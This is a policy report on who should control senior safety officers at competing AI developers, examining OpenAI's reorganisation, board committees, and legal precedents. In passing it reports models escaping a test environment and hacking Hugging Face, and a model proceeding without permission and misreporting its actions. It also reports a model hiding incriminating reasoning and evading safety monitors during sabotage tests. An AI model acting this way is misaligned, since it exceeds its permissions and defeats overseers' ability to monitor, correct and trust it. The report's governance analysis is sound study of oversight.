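# Who should appoint, remove and direct senior safety officers at competing AI developers

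## What a safety officer does and who controls the post today

A handful of companies build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta and xAI (Grok). Each employs people to judge whether a new model is safe enough to train further, use inside the company or release to the public. Their job titles differ, and at some firms several people share the work. In this report, "safety officer" means the senior person answerable for that judgment.

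An unfavourable judgment from a safety officer can delay a very valuable product, and the executives who want to release it are usually the ones who hired the officer. Company management could keep the power to appoint, remove and direct safety officers, or a committee of independent directors could take it over. A public regulator could hold a veto over each candidate. A more ambitious option is for one central authority to choose the officers at every competing developer. A more modest proposal leaves the choice with management but places independent outsiders alongside the officer.

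### What the officer decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) illustrates the work step by step. Staff first decide which of a model's abilities could lead to severe harm, meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI tracks three such abilities: helping with biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases an existing danger, and "Critical" when it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. Before deployment, testers check whether the model has reached either threshold.

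At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. These might include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring how people use it, or restricting who gets access. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development too. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, reviews the evidence and can recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or narrower conditions of release.

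Most of this work takes judgment. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out. Two competent people could disagree about the same test results, so it matters who interprets them and what that person stands to lose.

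The judgment can also delay a model. In September 2026 OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cyber capability, the first time it had given any model that rating, and delayed parts of the model's development and launch while it strengthened protections, according to Infobae's *El exjefe de seguridad de OpenAI volvió a la empresa* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (sandboxed research, use by the company's own employees, and release to outsiders) and requires a safety review before a model moves from one to the next, so the question also arises before launch.

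### Five powers over one post

Control of such a post consists of five powers: to choose the officer, remove them, set their pay and budget, instruct them, and receive their reports. An ordinary manager holds all five over an employee, but they can easily be divided among different people or bodies.

A school nurse may be employed by the local health service, which hires her, pays her, tells her how to treat patients and can dismiss her. The head teacher decides which room she works in and which mornings she comes, and she tells him when an illness is spreading. He cannot order her to declare a feverish child fit for sports day, or dismiss her if he dislikes her answer, but he can still hinder her work by giving her an unsuitable room.

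In this arrangement, which organisations call dual reporting, the nurse answers to one body for her professional judgment and to another for day-to-day administration. Her case also suggests that the power to appoint may matter less on its own than it first appears. A safety officer gains little from being chosen by an independent body if the chief executive sets the officer's pay and is the only person who reads the officer's reports. But an officer whom the chief executive picked may find it easier to deliver bad news if dismissal requires proof of misconduct or neglect, a protection lawyers call removal for cause.

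### OpenAI's rules on paper

At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee holds most of these powers. Under the Preparedness Framework, that person appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and its chair, finds the resources to carry out the framework, and makes the final decision on whether to deploy, including whether to accept any remaining risk. The group cannot stop a release or, in OpenAI's word, "filibuster", because management may decide without its participation.

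The framework has no rule on removing a member of the group. But members serve one-year terms, and management decides whether to reappoint them, so it can drop an unwelcome member when the term ends.

OpenAI's board may reverse management's decisions, and its Safety and Security Committee can delay a major release until safety concerns are resolved, as OpenAI (2025) told governments before that year's AI summit in Paris. The weak point is that the directors' prescribed source of information is the leadership whose decisions they are supposed to check, since the framework lets the committee require reports "from OpenAI Leadership". Employees have a partial way around this for themselves, because any of them may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive material.

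It is harder to identify a single safety officer at OpenAI. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions a Head of Safety Systems and a Head of Preparedness, but only in a list of people who may propose changes to the document. It does not specify who appoints them, who can remove them or whether either can block a release. Legal responsibility for compliance falls on companies rather than individuals. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the European Union, where the Irish company's directors also oversee risk. When three dismissed safety employees wrote to those in charge of safety in October 2026, they addressed three bodies at once, as the opening line of *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (Korbak, Wang and Balesni) shows.

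In practice, management chooses who holds the post. In December 2025, OpenAI advertised for a Head of Preparedness to lead the strategy and execution of its Preparedness Framework (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows*, 2025). Two months later, chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that the job had gone to Dylan Scandinaro, who had worked on safety at Anthropic (The Decoder, *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*). Aleksander Madry, who led the original Preparedness team from 2023, moved to a role in AI reasoning in mid-2024 and left OpenAI in May 2026. Infobae reports that he agreed to return that October to work on safety because Altman and chief scientist Jakub Pachocki had asked him to.

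These rules may not last. OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). In its November post on managing risk, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. That is looser than the 2025 text, which makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment within the framework's scope. But the wording comes from a blog post, not the framework itself, so it is weak evidence of a change in the rules.

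### The reorganisation of July 2026

OpenAI rearranged its safety staff in the summer of 2026, which shows how much management can do with its powers. In early July Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told colleagues that he was leaving. Wired broke the story on 10 July, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) summarizes it. Heidecke had joined in 2021 as an AI safety analyst and succeeded Lilian Weng in 2024, when she left to co-found Thinking Machines Lab. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that his work included alignment (getting models to behave as their makers intend) and the evaluations for dangerous capabilities.

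He left after OpenAI decided to merge its safety and research organisations. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese had been vice president of research and head of alignment, and took the new role of vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese while OpenAI looked for a permanent successor. The separate post of Head of Preparedness stayed in place, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). Several other senior safety staff left that summer, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026).

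To explain the merger, Mark Chen wrote in the memo that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, and that the safety work had become harder to coordinate. He told Wired that safety should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. A reviewer who first sees a model shortly before launch can do little except object, so there is some merit in having reviewers work with the researchers earlier, when changes are easier to make.

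The drawback is that the executive who hears the safety teams' warnings now also answers for research, so a finding that would slow research down has to pass through someone with a stake in both. Stan notes that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. Reports from the first days of the new structure could not show whether it changed any safety judgment, but they do show that management named the interim head and decided whom she would report to. Neither of OpenAI's two frameworks required management to seek the board committee's consent.

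### The other four developers

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have also published frameworks. Companies revise these documents often, so the table below compares specific editions: Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025), Meta's Frontier AI Framework (February 2025), xAI's Risk Management Framework (August 2025) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025).

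| Developer | Post or body | Who chooses | Line of reporting | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group and its chair | Chief executive or designee | To the chief executive or designee | Recommends only; the board may reverse management's decision |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | No rule | Notifies the board of serious breaches of the policy | Approves training and deployment decisions |
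| Google DeepMind | Internal safety councils | No rule | No rule for an individual officer | A governance body must accept the safety case before general release |
| Meta | No individual officer | No rule | Review teams report to senior leaders | Senior leaders decide |
| xAI | "Risk owners" for areas such as cyber | xAI designates them | No rule | No stated power to block |

Anthropic's officer had the strongest formal position because the policy made approving deployments part of the job, but it did not specify who could remove the officer. In 2024 Anthropic had also given the post to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also its chief science officer, so it combined research leadership and safety approval in one person well before OpenAI's merger. At Google DeepMind, committees had the power to hold up a release. Committees are harder to dismiss than an individual, but the members of these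 were mostly company executives. None of the five texts in the table sets out grounds for dismissing a safety officer or gives the decision to anyone outside management. In the United States, the usual rule of at-will employment therefore applies, and an employer may dismiss someone at any time for any lawful reason.

### What the law requires

Legislators have so far regulated mainly what companies must do and publish, and rarely whom they appoint. The European Union comes closest to regulating the post itself. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

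That chapter requires a signatory to allocate responsibility for "systemic risk" (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models) across the levels of its organisation. It separates four tasks: overseeing how the company handles the risk, owning the risk, supporting and monitoring the work, and giving assurance that it is adequate. Regulators will presume that an allocation is sufficient if it meets the conditions set out in the chapter. One condition is that the executive in charge of support and monitoring, for example a chief risk officer, is not also responsible for core business such as research or product development.

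OpenAI's new vice president of research and safety does not clearly meet that condition, but this does not mean OpenAI has broken the Code. The condition describes only one way to satisfy the underlying duty, and OpenAI may have assigned the monitoring task to someone else (its Frontier Governance Framework names no individual). Even a company that follows the Code fully can choose and dismiss the executive concerned.

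California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the internal governance practices they will use to implement it. The law does not create a safety post. It forbids developers to retaliate against staff who work on the gravest risks and report a serious danger through protected channels, but otherwise leaves the employer's power to dismiss them unchanged. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while letting government bodies verify their claims.

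New York's RAISE Act initially went a little further. The version the state legislature passed in June 2025 would have required each large developer to designate senior personnel responsible for compliance, though the company could still have chosen them and replaced them at will. The governor signed the act that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it to bring it closer to California's SB 53. Illinois has taken the same general approach with SB 315, and Ziosi counts both states among those that SB 53 inspired. This similarity suggests, but does not prove for every clause, that both states leave appointment and removal to the company.

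### A week before release

In a hypothetical case that illustrates these rules, a developer called Norhaven plans to release a model in seven days. Its published framework requires the model's safeguards to block at least 99% of expert testers' attempts to get help with attacking a hospital's computer network. In the final round, 6% of attempts succeed. The safety officer concludes that the model has failed a required test and should not be released.

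The chief executive has read the same figures and wants to go ahead. She argues that the testers were far more skilled than ordinary users and that the engineers expect a fix within a month. A competitor will launch a comparable model the same week, so holding Norhaven's back would protect very few hospitals. These arguments are plausible, and the officer cannot show that any of them is wrong in the time available.

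Suppose Norhaven has copied OpenAI's rules. The officer can take the finding to the advisory group, which can recommend a delay. The chief executive can then overrule them both and accept the remaining risk. The directors can reverse her decision if they hear about the failed test within the week, but the framework makes her their main source of information. After the model is released, she can let the officer's term on the group lapse, move the officer to other work, or place the officer's teams under the head of research.

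Norhaven might still be penalized under California's law, because it would be shipping a model that had failed a test in its own published framework. The company's lawyers would reply that the same framework lets the chief executive accept residual risk, so she had followed it. If they lost that argument, the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation, which is less than one day's revenue for the smallest company these duties cover.

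## The case for letting company management choose

Norhaven's chief executive could overrule her safety officer because she held all five powers over the post, and defenders of company control think she should hold them. They see safety work as a branch of engineering, so they think the people who do it belong with the teams that build the models, under managers who can give them staff, computers and time. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, described AI safety in September 2026 as an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026).

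### Safety work where the models are built

OpenAI's response to an accident in July 2026 shows what they have in mind. Two of its models escaped a test environment, reached the open internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how OpenAI then expanded its monitoring. Automatic detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the alert goes to the safety, security and research teams together, who must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

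An outside office would struggle to run such a system. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, and the wider security work substantially delayed research. A chief executive can order researchers to accept the extra computing and the delays, while an officer with no standing in the company can only ask them to. OpenAI also introduced an alignment test that a model must pass before employees may use it, and this only works if the testers see the model long before its launch. OpenAI also said it merged safety and research in July so that safety staff would be involved early.

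Staff who work close to the models do not always respond quickly. On 20 September a research model in training got around OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitors raised the alarm after 15 minutes, but staff took roughly another two and a half hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the 30-minute rule covered that run, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

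Rumman Chowdhury directed Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, which published a study of how the platform's algorithm amplified political content. The team was an engineering unit within the core product organisation, which she considers a better place for it than a policy or research department. She told an interviewer in February 2026 that people in those departments face outward and "have to be invited to the product table" (Hindustan Times' *World lacks rigorous scientific methods to test AI safety*).

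After Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company dissolved Chowdhury's team. She concludes that such teams "cannot live at the mercy of companies or political organisations" and that the law should require their work. She had experience of both, having also left a US government role when the Trump administration reorganised the office. She therefore supports only part of the case for management. She wants safety staff inside the product organisation, but she does not want their existence to depend on the goodwill of whoever runs it.

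Those two positions are compatible because where an officer works is separate from who appoints them. The school nurse, for example, works in the school although the health service employs her. Defenders of company control therefore need another argument to get from "safety staff must sit with the engineers" to "management must choose them".

### Trust, skill and blame

One such argument is that engineers and executives may trust an officer chosen by management more than one chosen by an outsider. An engineer who notices something odd in a test may mention it to a colleague weeks before anyone would write it down as a finding, but may say nothing to a regulator's appointee, or may consult a lawyer first. Executives may also act faster on a warning from a person whose judgment they know. This is plausible, and Chowdhury's experience fits it, but neither her account nor OpenAI's compares officers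 chosen by management with officers chosen by someone else. Engineers could also trust management's appointee less if they doubt that the appointee will pass on bad news.

A second reason is that the companies know who the experts are. Few people have tested the most capable models, and most of those who have worked at the companies that build them. OpenAI, for example, found its Head of Preparedness at Anthropic. People in the industry told reporters that the US government's testing body, the Centre for AI Standards and Innovation, lacks the expertise and money to examine these models properly, according to ETV Bharat. They have an interest in that conclusion, but it may still be right. Even so, an outside body short of expertise could ask the companies for names and then choose among them. Companies can also lose the experts they have. Axios reported that the people who left OpenAI in the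 summer of 2026 included Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams, and Joshua Achiam, a former head of mission alignment.

The third argument is that a chief executive can avoid blame if someone else appoints the safety officer. When her model causes harm, she can point out that the officer approved it. The officer also has reason to refuse releases too often, because he takes the blame for a bad one and gets no credit for a good one. A chief executive who chooses the officer, hears the evidence and makes the decision herself is clearly responsible for the result.

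For this to work, people outside the company have to know who is responsible, which has not been easy to find out at OpenAI. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team and divided the work among existing teams by subject. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. A spokesperson said that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, "our head of safety". That is a clear line of responsibility, but according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had not previously named the executive at the end of it. Outsiders learned the name because the company was rebutting the Financial Times report.

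### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

The best evidence for management's side came a month later. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship GPT-6 Astra, in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which Jain said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

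Jain explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview, quoted at length in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026). GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It would also continue with a task without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used external tools when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) adds that in some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done.

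The model had improved in another respect, becoming less prone to what Jain called "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task gets hard (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*). Jain described a trade-off, which could arise because a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle may also keep going when it should stop and ask. Someone who understands how the researchers trained the model is well placed to judge whether they can fix one fault without bringing back the other, which supports the engineering view.

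A safety head whom management had appointed two months earlier reported a failure, and the company dropped a planned launch. That disproves the strongest form of the case against company control, that such an officer can never prevail, but it does not show how often one does. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* calls the decision a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds, and a company has little reason to announce when it overrules a warning.

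The press accounts also leave out most of the information needed to judge the arrangement. They attribute the decision to OpenAI without specifying whether Jain, Altman, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee made it. Jain may have recommended stopping the release, or may only have explained a choice others had made. It is not known whether any executive argued for going ahead. Free Press Journal points out that the Journal did not identify the two safety evaluations on which the model had slipped. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the model missed a fixed pass mark or managers weighed the results case by case.

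OpenAI was under unusual pressure. Since July it had dealt with the Hugging Face break-in and with another model's access to an Australian health database. After the incident of 20 September, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. The halt lasted 11 days, according to IT之家. Altman had also publicly backed a call for the industry to slow down. Releasing a model known to exceed its instructions would have been hard to defend that month, no matter who had appointed the safety head. Reece, a blogger with no stated inside source, presumes that OpenAI coordinated the Journal's article to lower expectations before the conference.

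The decision also probably cost OpenAI less than it appeared to. Customers still had plenty to use, since the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two further models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before, and a spokesperson promised more soon (Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*). Customers would also have been among the first to suffer from the scrapped model's faults, and they don't want to pay for an assistant that misreports its own work. Safety and commercial interest therefore largely favored the same decision. A safety officer appointed by management would face a harder test with a model that customers would love but that endangers other people.

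### The person judged controls the judge

The main objection to letting management choose is that the executive whose plans the officer judges also decides the officer's pay, budget and future. Even without making threats, she can appoint a sincere optimist, or an officer may learn which findings are welcome. A later section examines experiments on how far such conflicts of interest change people's judgments. The influence may also start before the officer has any findings to report. Chowdhury complains that AI companies "get to construct what safety means" and may test only for the harms they want to find. If management has chosen the tests, an officer can report every result honestly and still give a misleading picture.

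David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and helped draft its Preparedness Framework. After leaving in 2026, he wrote in The Atlantic that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking the care its technology needs, according to People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace*. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, as it had just done with GPT-6.1 Astra.

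Robinson's views partly support both sides. He thinks the underlying problem is the company's culture rather than particular rules or laws, and a new appointing body would not necessarily change that culture. But he also wants AI companies to run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake does not lead to disaster. That fits poorly with giving one chief executive the final say on everything.

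Defenders of company control answer that a chief executive has strong reasons to want an honest safety officer, because customers, courts and the press will punish an unsafe release. On 15 September 2026, days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that competition and liability give each company enough reason to act on safety by itself (CNA's *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI labs have enough incentive to build safely* (2026)). He wrote that every lab has the responsibility and the ability to train its models safely. He cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse agent for several months as an example, adding, "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would" (Associated Press' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026)).

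The argument is persuasive when the people harmed are customers. If an AI agent deletes a business's files, the business will cancel its subscription, tell others and perhaps sue. A chief executive who expects this will want to know about the fault beforehand. Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can delay a product voluntarily, though only Meta knows how serious the problem was and what the delay cost.

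The case for letting management choose is much weaker when the harm falls on outsiders. Hugging Face did not need to be an OpenAI customer to be attacked by its models, and those models were still being tested, so customers could not respond by refusing to buy them. A company's reputation suffers only if the public finds out. The remaining check is the courts, and Huang has cited civil and criminal liability as a check on companies whose agents go rogue (Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*). But victims first have to trace the harm to a particular model, which is difficult when criminals have used it and several competitors sell something similar. A company also cannot pay out more than it owns, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars.

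### Norhaven with a trusted officer

At its best, this arrangement could prevent Norhaven's crisis. The chief executive picks a respected engineer as safety officer and places the officer's staff with the people training the model. The staff notice the weak safeguards two months before launch, the engineers take a month to fix them, and the final tests are uneventful.

Suppose instead that the weakness appears only in the final round, a week before release. The officer tells the chief executive everything that afternoon. The chief executive trusts the officer and accepts the finding, and she and the officer work out what the company would lose by delaying the release.

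Delaying release by a month to repair the model would cost Norhaven $300 million. The estimated chance that criminals will use the unrepaired model for a wave of attacks on hospitals is 1%, and the estimated damage to hospitals and patients is $100 billion. That is an expected loss of $1 billion, so waiting is clearly worth it for society as a whole. But Norhaven's owners could lose no more than the $20 billion the company is worth, even if lawsuits and lost customers destroyed it. Their expected loss is therefore at most $200 million, which is less than the cost of the delay. If the chief executive counts only the company's own losses, she will release the model.

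## The case for a board committee that appoints and removes

Norhaven's chief executive would release the model because she counts only her company's losses, and the safety officer depends on her for the job. Directors who do not work for the company could change both. If a committee of them must approve the officer's appointment and only it can dismiss the officer, the chief executive no longer controls the post. If the directors also owe a duty to the public, they have to count the damage to the hospitals. The officer would still work beside the engineers, as defenders of company control want.

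### Independent agencies as a model

Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, took the idea from US independent agencies, which are public bodies that the president cannot freely direct. One example is the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. A president who controlled it could stimulate the economy before every election and leave the damage for later. Such control is difficult because the Fed's governors serve staggered 14-year terms, the president may remove them only for cause, and the Fed funds itself with interest from government securities it owns, so it does not have to ask Congress for money.

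Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, wants similar protection for the teams that test models inside AI developers. The board would have to ratify each appointment, and team members would be protected from removal. The company would also set aside funding for the teams that did not depend on its growth, so members could oppose a launch without risking their salaries. The teams would report directly to the board.

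Caputo thinks independent directors are not enough without protected internal teams. Directors learn about a model from the people who test it, so a chief executive who picks those people also shapes what the directors learn. A protected team, in turn, would not last long under a weak board. Caputo cites Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, who argues that a chief executive will eliminate any internal team unless some power in the company's basic structure can counterbalance her.

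His account of OpenAI describes the company on 28 October 2024. It was then trying to raise $6.5 billion at a valuation of $150 billion and planned to abandon the structure that had let its nonprofit board dismiss the chief executive. The Preparedness Team tested models and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to refer a case to the leadership and the board. The chief executive appointed the group after consulting the board, and its membership rotated every year.

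Much of this has changed. The nonprofit kept control of the business after all, under agreements made in October 2025, and OpenAI has since divided the preparedness work by subject and put its safety staff under a research executive. But Caputo's main concerns remain, because the chief executive still controls who sits on the group and its members still have no protection against removal.

The separate fund would be the hardest part of Caputo's plan to carry out. An endowment could pay salaries, but testing a large model also requires the company's own computers, and OpenAI's new monitoring requires even more of them. A fixed fund would soon be too small, and letting it grow with the company would bring back the dependence Caputo wants to remove. A guaranteed share of the company's computing might work better than money.

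Caputo admits that protected teams would slow a company down and use resources that could otherwise go into useful products. He also notes that American courts have turned against independent agencies, at least since the Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Seila Law v. CFPB*, partly because such agencies obstruct an elected president. He answers that there is more reason to insulate officials inside a company, because the profit motive can pull a company away from the public good, whereas a president is at least supposed to serve the public. His argument about motives is persuasive, but the directors would still not be accountable to the public, since voters choose neither them nor the chief executive. Caputo accepts that outside regulation would still be necessary.

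### Three lines of defence

Large companies have a standard way of separating those who take risks from those who check them. Jonas Schuett's *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) applies it to AI developers. Research and product teams manage the risks they create, specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge them, and internal auditors examine whether everyone else's controls work. The auditors are company employees, but they report their findings to the board.

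Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that a board needs internal auditors to tell it whether the company's methods for finding dangerous abilities in its models are adequate. Such abilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed, and once a model is in use, its developer may struggle to prevent harm.

A safety officer judges models and so belongs among the risk specialists. An auditor at Norhaven would check whether the testers had followed the procedure and whether the summary the directors received matched the results, but would not decide whether the model was fit for release. A board could therefore appoint the auditor and leave the safety officer to management, which would keep the chief executive clearly responsible for the release decision. The drawback is that an audit may come too late. If managers misreport a test in January, an audit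 in March may reveal it, but the model will already have been on sale for two months.

Schuett also warns that senior management can capture the auditors, and that auditing helps only if the auditors can recognise bad practices. A board that relied on an auditor would have to protect that post as carefully as Caputo wants to protect the safety teams.

### Officers whom management cannot dismiss alone

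American mutual funds have worked under a rule of this kind for two decades. A mutual fund pools savers' money, and a separate firm, the adviser, usually manages it. Under Rule 38a-1, which the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2003, each fund must have a chief compliance officer. The fund's board approves the officer's appointment and pay, and only the board can remove the officer. Each decision also needs approval from a majority of the directors who are independent of the adviser. The officer reports to the board in writing at least once a year and meets the independent directors separately.

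The rule therefore gives independent directors a say in the compliance officer's appointment, removal and pay, and has the officer report to them directly. It also forbids the adviser's staff from coercing or misleading the officer. The adviser still has some influence, because the officer is often its employee and may hope for a career there.

A closer precedent for AI developers is the 2019 order against Facebook by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which also imposed a $5 billion penalty for privacy violations. The order required Facebook to set up a privacy committee of independent directors. The company proposes the compliance officers who run its privacy programme, but the committee must approve them and only the committee can remove them, so Mark Zuckerberg cannot dismiss them from those posts himself, even though he controls most of the shareholder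 votes. He and the officers must separately certify to the FTC every quarter that the programme complies with the order, and each faces personal penalties for a false certificate. An outside assessor also examines the programme and reports to the committee.

European banking law protects a similar post more narrowly. Under Article 76 of Directive 2013/36/EU, a bank may not remove its head of risk management without the prior approval of the directors who oversee the bank rather than run it. The head of risk can also report directly to those directors. But the article does not give them the power to appoint the head of risk, so a chief executive could still pick someone agreeable.

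The record of the Facebook order is mixed. Two of the FTC's five commissioners voted against the settlement, and one of them, Rohit Chopra, objected that it left the company's structure and financial incentives unchanged. In May 2023 the FTC accused the company, by then called Meta, of failing to comply fully with the order. It reported that the outside assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme and proposed stricter terms, including a ban on profiting from the data of users under 18. Meta disputed the accusations.

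Some of the alleged misconduct involved an app for children and dated from before the committee existed, so it is not evidence against the committee. The assessor's findings are more relevant because they concern a programme run by officers the committee had approved. Protecting those officers evidently did not ensure that the programme worked well, although the order did produce an outside assessment that the FTC could use. The dispute does not show whether the committee ever rejected a candidate or blocked a dismissal, which would be the best test of its power over the officers.

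### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee began as a much weaker body. When OpenAI announced it in May 2024, chief executive Sam Altman was one of the four directors who led it, and it could only make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024). According to Fortune (2024), Altman left the committee in September 2024, when it gained authority to supervise safety evaluations and delay launches. Zico Kolter, who directs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* reported that company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models.

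The committee's powers gained firmer backing in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which has a stated public purpose as well as owners who expect a profit. Its nonprofit parent, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in their states, agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

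Under the terms listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can demand further safeguards or halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission of benefiting humanity, not stockholders' financial interests. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board but may observe all its meetings. A memorandum between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) adds a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

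The committee has considerable power over models, but neither set of commitments lets it choose, pay or dismiss the people who judge them. The nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors, but management chooses the safety staff. If the committee distrusted a safety head, it could refuse to approve a model until OpenAI replaced that person. That would be a clumsy way to influence an appointment, and it would not help a good safety head whom management wanted to remove.

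The committee has used its authority. Kolter testified in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman, that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had caused other delays by asking for more information. He reported no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups that considers the 2025 restructuring a loss for the public, called this encouraging but noted that nobody had disclosed when or why the committee intervened.

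Its part in the release of GPT-6 Astra is less clear. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that the company's safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, on the day of the release, listed many improvements and one important regression. Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. When testers instructed it to carry out certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors.

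The committee's approval right is meant for decisions like whether to release a model that behaves better in most tests but is harder to monitor. Neither document mentions the committee, so it is unclear from them whether the directors approved the release, attached conditions or were only briefed. In a November blog post, OpenAI wrote that its risk determinations "may be" overseen by the committee, which is weaker than a right of approval, although a blog post cannot cancel the contract.

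Paul Christiano joined the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The OpenAI Foundation also made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. He also advises the US government's AI testing body, where he will take no part in model evaluations or anything that concerns OpenAI. According to Mint, he wrote on joining that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to bring the risk of losing control of AI down to an acceptable level.

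A director with Christiano's background can read a test report without relying on management to interpret it. His arrival also reduces the overlap between the two boards, because Kolter had been the only nonprofit director who was not on the company's board. Delaware's list required a second such director within a year. But the announcement of his appointment gave the committee no new power over safety staff. Christiano asked the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*.

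### Anthropic's trust and the White House Accord

Anthropic has placed its independent check above the board. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors, a number designed to grow to a majority. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, as Caputo notes, so the directors they choose owe their seats to people who do not profit from a launch.

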